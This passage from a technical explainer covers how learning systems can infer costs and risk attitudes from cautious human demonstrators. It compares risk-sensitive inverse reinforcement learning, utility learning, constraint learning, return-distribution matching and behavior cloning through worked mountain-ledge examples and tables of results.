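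Existing records sometimes contain the necessary variation, such as trips along the same road on dry and icy days, but this depends on luck. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do.

Researchers can also ask people what they would do. The evidence suggests that hypothetical choices about money are fairly close to real ones. *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* compared paid and unpaid versions of four standard tasks among private investors, professional investors and students. In 10 of 12 comparisons, payment made no significant difference. In the other two, professionals and students were slightly more cautious when their choices affected their pay. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Real and hypothetical monetary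 rewards modulate risk taking in the brain*, found a clearer difference in a game where people inflate a virtual balloon. After losing money, players took less risk if the money was real. Hypothetical answers may therefore understate caution, especially after something has gone wrong. Neither study involved physical danger.

General questions about risk have a different weakness, because a rating of seven out of ten does not give a planner the value of α it needs. Still, according to *How people know their risk preference* (2020), people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks are more stable than their choices in laboratory lotteries and predict real-world risk-taking better. When more than 3,000 people explained their ratings, they tended to cite things they had done.

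The greatest difficulty may be that people do not have one risk attitude. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, so one measure typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. The correlation was around 0.1 or less between different types of measure, such as self-ratings and lottery tasks.

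Measurement error is part of the problem. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.25 for behavioral tasks, compared with 0.61 for self-ratings. But differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether the measures covered the same area of life explained about 11%. *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* (2022) cites four studies that compared rewards such as money and health, and all four found that risk attitudes sometimes varied.

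These correlations describe differences between people, and many of the measures were not designed to estimate anything like α. They are still a strong reason to collect the risky choices in the setting where the planner will operate. A robot that walks mountain paths should get its α from choices between paths, at stakes close to the real ones, because an α estimated from lottery questions may be a poor description of how the same person chooses paths.

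## Choosing a correction

When a learned cost function reflects the demonstrator's caution, the right correction depends on why they were cautious and where the machine will operate.

### Whether to copy the caution

If the caution comes from a mistaken estimate of the hazard, the machine should keep the demonstrator's costs and correct the estimate. For example, the risk-neutral pessimist believes that one crossing in five ends in a fall and switches routes when the safe path costs about 25. A learner that uses the true probability of 0.02 infers a fall cost of about 1000 from these choices. Using the pessimist's believed probability instead gives a fall cost of (25 − 5)/0.2 = 100. With this cost and the true probability, a planner calculates an expected cost of 7 for the ledge, so it crosses when the safe path costs 8, as the pessimist would after learning the real odds.

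If the caution is a preference, the machine should usually reproduce it, which requires both the fall cost of 100 and the demonstrator's risk attitude. An exception is a machine that works for someone other than the demonstrator. The cautious van driver takes the valley road to avoid a two-hour trip, but a company with a thousand deliveries over a winter may care mostly about the average time, and the pass would save it 7 minutes per delivery on average.

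A demonstrator can both overestimate the chance of a fall and be risk-averse. One who puts that chance at 0.04 and uses CVaR at α = 0.2 also assigns the ledge a cost of 25. Correcting only the belief lowers this to 15, so the machine should still choose a safe path over the ledge if the path costs 8, but not if it costs 20.

The set of distorted probabilities that a learner infers can help distinguish a preference from a mistake. For a well-informed risk-averse demonstrator, this set includes the true probabilities. CVaR, for example, allows any multiplier up to 1/α, including 1, which leaves a probability unchanged. In the driving game, Singh and colleagues inferred that participant 2 gave braking by the lead car a weight between 0.5 and 0.85, when its true probability was 0.3. Even the lowest weight is too high, so participant 2 probably overestimated how often the lead car would brake,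 although a fit to one minute of driving could also produce such a range by chance. If it was a mistake, a machine that knows the true probability should use 0.3 and keep the cost weights from the risk-sensitive fit.

### Five corrections on the ledge

The table compares five corrections, each fitted to the original ledge and then used in the four new environments. The demonstrator crosses when there is a guard rail, or when the drop is certain and the other route costs 150. The demonstrator takes the safe route when the risk is halved or the ledge is icy.

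| Correction | What it estimates | What it must be told | What it carries over | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer costs and risk attitude together | Fall cost and distorted probabilities | Possible outcomes and dynamics | Both estimates | None, if it stores the distortion as ratios |
| Learn a utility | The value of each total cost | Costs and dynamics | The utility | Possibly lower risk and ice |
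| Learn a limit | The highest acceptable chance of a fall | Costs and dynamics | The limit | Certain drop, for a limit of 0.5% |
| Match the distribution of returns | How often each total occurs | Costs, in the practical versions | The old distribution | Guard rail and ice |
| Copy the policy | The choice in each state | Nothing more | The habit | Guard rail and certain drop |

### Inferring costs and risk attitude together

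Before a planner is given a risk measure, the costs have to be fitted again under a model that includes the risk attitude. Adding the risk measure to the costs already learned can count the caution twice. Under solution B, where the fall cost is already 1000, a planner that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 assigns the original ledge a cost of 205 instead of 25. Under solution C, the risk measure changes nothing, because a location penalty is a certain cost.

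Singh and colleagues represent this attitude by a risk envelope, the set P of distorted probabilities behind a coherent risk measure. For an uncertain cost Z, the measure is

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q_i Z_i.

When the costs are known, their algorithm starts with every possible distribution and uses each demonstration to rule some out. On the ledge, a demonstrator who crosses when the safe path costs 26 must give a fall a weight of at most 0.21, since at that weight crossing also costs 5 + 0.21 × 100 = 26. A refusal rules out nothing, since someone more cautious would have refused too. The remaining set always contains the true envelope, so the learner never underestimates the demonstrator's caution.

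This method becomes intractable for tasks with several decisions in a row, such as the driving game, because the learner would also have to work out what the driver would have done after maneuvers that the leader never made. For the game, Singh and colleagues therefore used a statistical fit. They described the envelope by a lower and an upper bound on the weight of each of the leader's four maneuvers. For given bounds and cost weights, the model calculates the risk-adjusted cost τ(u) of each candidate driving sequence u and assigns u a probability proportional to exp(−βτ(u)). The fit adjusts the eight bounds and six cost weights together to maximize the probability of the observed driving. The fit lacks the earlier method's guarantee that the learner will not underestimate caution. The learner still needs demonstrations that can separate probability weights from costs, since only their products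 affect the choices.

The bounds are probabilities, so they have to change when the hazard's probability changes. If the leader braked only 5% of the time, participant 2's unchanged envelope would still give braking a weight of at least 0.5. Dividing the bounds by the old probability of 0.3 gives multipliers of about 1.7 to 2.8, and multiplying these by the new probability of 0.05 gives weights of about 0.08 to 0.14.

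On the ledge, an unchanged envelope with a highest weight of 0.2 on falling gives a valuation of 25 in every environment. The planner would then avoid the railed ledge and cross the icy one, as it does under solution C. If the learner instead stores the multiplier of 10 and caps weights at 1, the planner makes all the demonstrator's choices. This rescaling is exact for CVaR but not for the exponential rule.

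Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe caution with a curve from prospect theory. They apply it not to the rewards themselves, as Chan and colleagues did with loss aversion, but to the difference y between how well a step turned out and how well the agent expected it to turn out:

v(y) = k₊ × y^ζ₊ for y above zero, and v(y) = −k₋ × |y|^ζ₋ otherwise.

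A larger k₋ gives more weight to bad surprises, and the exponents set the curvature of each half of the curve. The agent values an option at the level where good and bad surprises balance on average. On the ledge, with both exponents and k₊ set to 1, k₋ = 12.25 gives a valuation of 25. An uneventful crossing is 20 better than that valuation and a fall is 80 worse, and these balance because 0.98 × 20 = 0.02 × 12.25 × 80. The same parameters give valuations of 5, 16, 89 and 105 in the four new environments, so this model also reproduces all the demonstrator's choices.

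However, the learner is given the rewards and infers only the shape of the curve, which describes risk attitude. In the mountain example, it would need to be told the fall cost.

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method in a grid world where a move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. The goal gave a reward of 1, and some squares gave penalties. They simulated agents with five typical routes, from risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, and gave the learner 1,000 paths from each. They measured error as the average distance between the learned and true action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For agents with the prospect-theory curve, the error was 0.015 to 0.047. A smoothed version of the curve lowered it to 0.010 to 0.013. In every case, the learned policy's most likely route was the same as the agent's.

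They also used real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C., to simulate ride-sharing passengers deciding whether to accept a price or wait. The errors were at most 0.013. Both tests show that the method can reproduce behavior in the environment where the learner observed it, but neither test changed the probabilities afterwards or used real people's choices.

### Learning a utility for known costs

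Lazzati and Metelli assume the rewards are known and infer only the utility function U of a demonstrator who maximizes E[U(G)], where G is the total reward. Their algorithm CATY-UL accepts or rejects a candidate utility, as in the refitting check. Their other algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, returns a single utility that is nearly compatible with the demonstrations.

TRACTOR-UL starts from a guess at the utility function, finds the best policy under it, and compares how often that policy and the demonstrator reach each total reward. It then lowers the utility of totals the policy reaches more often and raises the utility of totals the demonstrator reaches more often, while keeping the function increasing and not too steep. It repeats these steps until the two distributions of total reward agree.

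Any increasing utility gives the right choice when nothing is uncertain, so this correction always works for the guard rail and the certain drop. The original trips are less help with the other two environments, because they show only that the demonstrator prefers a certain total cost of 8 to a 2% chance of 105 and a 98% chance of 5. The choice on the icy ledge depends on the utility of a total cost of 40, which could be almost anything between the utilities of 8 and 105.

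TRACTOR-UL's updates can also fit the caution by changing the wrong part of the utility. If the first guess is risk-neutral, its best policy crosses the ledge, with a total cost of 5 on 98% of trips and 105 on 2%. The updates therefore change the value of 5 almost 50 times as much as the value of 105. With small steps, the safe path becomes optimal when the costs of 5 and 8 count as about 5.5 and 7.5, while 105 still counts as about 105. The learned utility then has a weaker dislike of walking farther and almost the same dislike of falling. A planner using it would cross both the half-risk ledge and the icy one.

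Lazzati and Metelli ran the algorithm on data from their survey participants, and for one participant the best step size was 100. They argue that such large steps worked partly because many utilities fit demonstrations from a single environment. When they simulated several environments, fewer utilities fit, and much smaller steps could work better.

Another weakness of expected utility is that a utility fitted to moderate costs may give strange results for large ones. Singh and colleagues take this point from a 2000 theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that even slight risk aversion over moderate costs can imply implausibly strong aversion to large ones. The exponential rule with b = 0.042 values the original ledge at 25, as does CVaR at α = 0.1. If a fall cost 1000 instead of 100, the exponential rule would value the same ledge at about 912, and CVaR would value it at 205.

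Lazzati and Metelli leave open how to learn rewards and utility together, so their method is most useful when the costs, such as minutes or money, are already known, or when we can first determine them from choices that involve no uncertainty.

### Learning a limit instead of a penalty

A hard limit accurately describes a demonstrator who would refuse a hazard however costly the alternative. For example, a mountain guide's employer may forbid any route with more than a 0.5% chance of a fall. The guide would use the railed ledge and avoid the half-risk and icy ledges. The guide would also accept a cost of 150 to avoid the certain drop, but the cautious demonstrator would not.

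When a demonstrator weighs costs against risks, a planner with a limit can be too cautious in one case and not cautious enough in another. The cautious demonstrator crosses the original ledge when the safe path costs more than 25, but a planner with the guide's limit would never cross it. If the chance of a fall is 0.4%, the limit no longer rules out the ledge. A risk-neutral planner then assigns the ledge a cost of 5.4 and crosses when the safe path costs 8, while the demonstrator assigns it a cost of 9 and stays on the path.

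Making the detour longer is a simple way to tell a limit from a trade-off. If the demonstrator keeps taking the detour however long it gets, a limit is a reasonable model, at least over the lengths tested. In Lindner and colleagues' experiments, learned constraints stayed safe in new tasks where learned penalties did not, but the demonstrators in those experiments were obeying limits.

A correction can include both a limit and a cost. Chen and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Chaubey and others that learns a cost function and explicit constraints together from safe trajectories. It could suit demonstrations from a driver who trades time against comfort but will not cross a solid line.

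### Matching the distribution of returns

Someone who only wants the machine to get results like the demonstrator's may not need to know why the demonstrator was cautious. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, looks for a policy whose total rewards have the same distribution as the demonstrator's. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the two policies' CVaRs at level α differ by at most ε/α, so when α is small, policies with similar distributions can still differ much more in their worst outcomes.

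The main algorithms require known rewards. RS-BC counts how often the demonstrator took each action in a given state, at a given time and with a given total reward so far, and copies those frequencies. RS-KT also uses the dynamics. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of total reward directly and finds the policy whose distribution is closest to it.

Lazzati and Metelli compared these algorithms with behavior cloning on 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps. The simulated demonstrators took their past rewards into account. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator.

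| Method | 20 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.099 | 0.069 | 0.068 |

Behavior cloning stopped improving because its policy could not depend on past rewards. In problems with 300 states, RS-BC had an error of 0.166 even with 10,000 demonstrations, hardly better than behavior cloning's 0.174. The distribution that RS-KT is designed to match was accurate to within 0.008, so RS-KT's error should be at most about twice that. Lazzati and Metelli did not run the full RS-KT algorithm at this size because its planning step is slow.

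A moderate number of demonstrations is provably enough when the rewards are unknown but the dynamics are known. The proof assumes that a computer can find a policy that matches the demonstrator under every possible reward function at once, but it doesn't include a practical algorithm for finding one.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward for each action as random and learns its whole distribution, without requiring the rewards to be known in advance. It looks for rewards under which the demonstrator does at least as well as the learned policy at every point of the return distribution, from the worst outcomes to the best. In a five-by-five grid, a simulated risk-averse agent chose a reliable goal over one with a variable reward in nine of ten demonstrations. The method inferred that both goals were valuable and that one had a variable reward, while a Bayesian method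 that matched only average returns missed the variability.

The researchers also applied the method to 159 recorded behavior sequences from mice exploring an arena. The average rewards it inferred correlated at about 0.3 with the animals' dopamine signals. This modestly supports the idea that the learned rewards reflect something real, but it does not test whether the method inferred the right risk attitude.

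The user has to choose the risk attitude. Most of the experiments used CVaR at a level of 0.05, and the researchers found that other choices worked about as well if they were not too far from the demonstrator's real preference. The 2026 version of the paper leaves learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

Neither method was designed for a change in the hazard. On the original mountain, the demonstrator's total is always 8. With a guard rail, a planner built to match this distribution still takes the safe path, although the total for crossing is now only 5. On the icy mountain, the safe route's total of 40 is 32 away from 8. The ledge's total is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 97 = 31.2 away on average, so the planner crosses. A learned reward distribution can cause a similar problem if it includes the old 2% chance of a fall in the reward for stepping onto the ledge.

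### Keeping the demonstrated policy

If the machine will work only in the conditions where the data came from, it can copy the demonstrator without inferring costs. When the simulated demonstrators' choices did not depend on past rewards, behavior cloning matched their returns better than RS-BC and RS-KT did, with an error of 0.003 after 10,000 demonstrations, and it needed no information about rewards. If a demonstrator's caution depends on earlier gains or losses, the copied policy needs their running total as an input.

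Outside those conditions, the copy may be too cautious. On the mountain, it would waste 3 units by ignoring the guard rail and 45 by avoiding the certain drop. It may also not be cautious enough, like the copied helmsman in a stronger wind or the driver who keeps a dry-road gap on a wet road. The user should therefore record the ranges of hazard probabilities, noise levels and detour lengths in the demonstrations. Outside those ranges, the machine should stop or ask someone instead of planning with costs untested there.

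### The case against a richer model

A model with a risk attitude can always fit the training data at least as well as a risk-neutral one, because it includes risk neutrality as a special case, so a better fit alone is not enough reason to prefer it. In the driving game, the cost weights had to sum to one, so the risk-neutral model had five free weights. The risk-sensitive model had eight more parameters, and a minute of training data contained only about 40 decisions.

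Singh and colleagues blamed slight overfitting for the richer model's four clear misses with participant 2, and suggested that more data would narrow the range of weights it gives to braking. Over all ten participants, though, the richer model did better in 37 of 40 comparisons on test data, which covered position and speed along and across the road. It did worse in the other three, by between 0.3% and 3%. Overfitting was therefore a small problem in that experiment.

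Identification may be a more serious problem. Even without risk aversion, behavior determines the costs only up to a potential, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms for demonstrators who maximize reward plus an entropy term. A risk attitude adds another unknown. On the original ledge, a fall cost of 50 with α = 0.05 and a fall cost of 200 with α = 0.2 both give a valuation of 25, so more trips past that ledge would not show which pair is right. For the certain drop, the two pairs give valuations of 55 and 205, so a planner whose other route costs 150 would accept the drop only under the first.

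A model with only one risk parameter is easier to fit, but it can have the wrong form. In Ratliff and Mazumdar's grid world, the error was at most 0.0022 when both the agent and the learner used a one-parameter exponential curve. When the learner used that curve to fit an agent with a prospect-theory curve, the error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for a learner that also used a prospect-theory curve. Unneeded parameters can also hurt performance. Tung and colleagues' prospect-theory learner did worse than a simpler one when users were risk-neutral.

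It therefore makes sense to start with a single parameter such as α and add more only if the simple model predicts held-out choices poorly. Those choices should include different hazard probabilities and, if possible, a case where an accident is certain.

### Matching the correction to the situation

| Situation | Correction |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator misjudges the hazard | Refit the costs with the demonstrator's estimate, then plan with the true probabilities |
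| The demonstrator saw something that the learner did not | Add the missing information to the state and refit |
| The caution is a preference, and the hazard will change | Infer costs and risk attitude together, and store the distortion as ratios |
| The costs are known, and caution depends on earlier gains or losses | Learn a utility from several environments |
| The demonstrator refuses however long the detour is | Learn a limit |
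| The costs are known, the environment will stay the same, and the spread of results matters | Match the distribution of returns |
| There is one rare hazard, and its probability will stay within the demonstrated range | Keep the inflated outcome cost |
| The conditions will stay the same, and the costs are unknown | Copy the policy, and stop or ask for help elsewhere |
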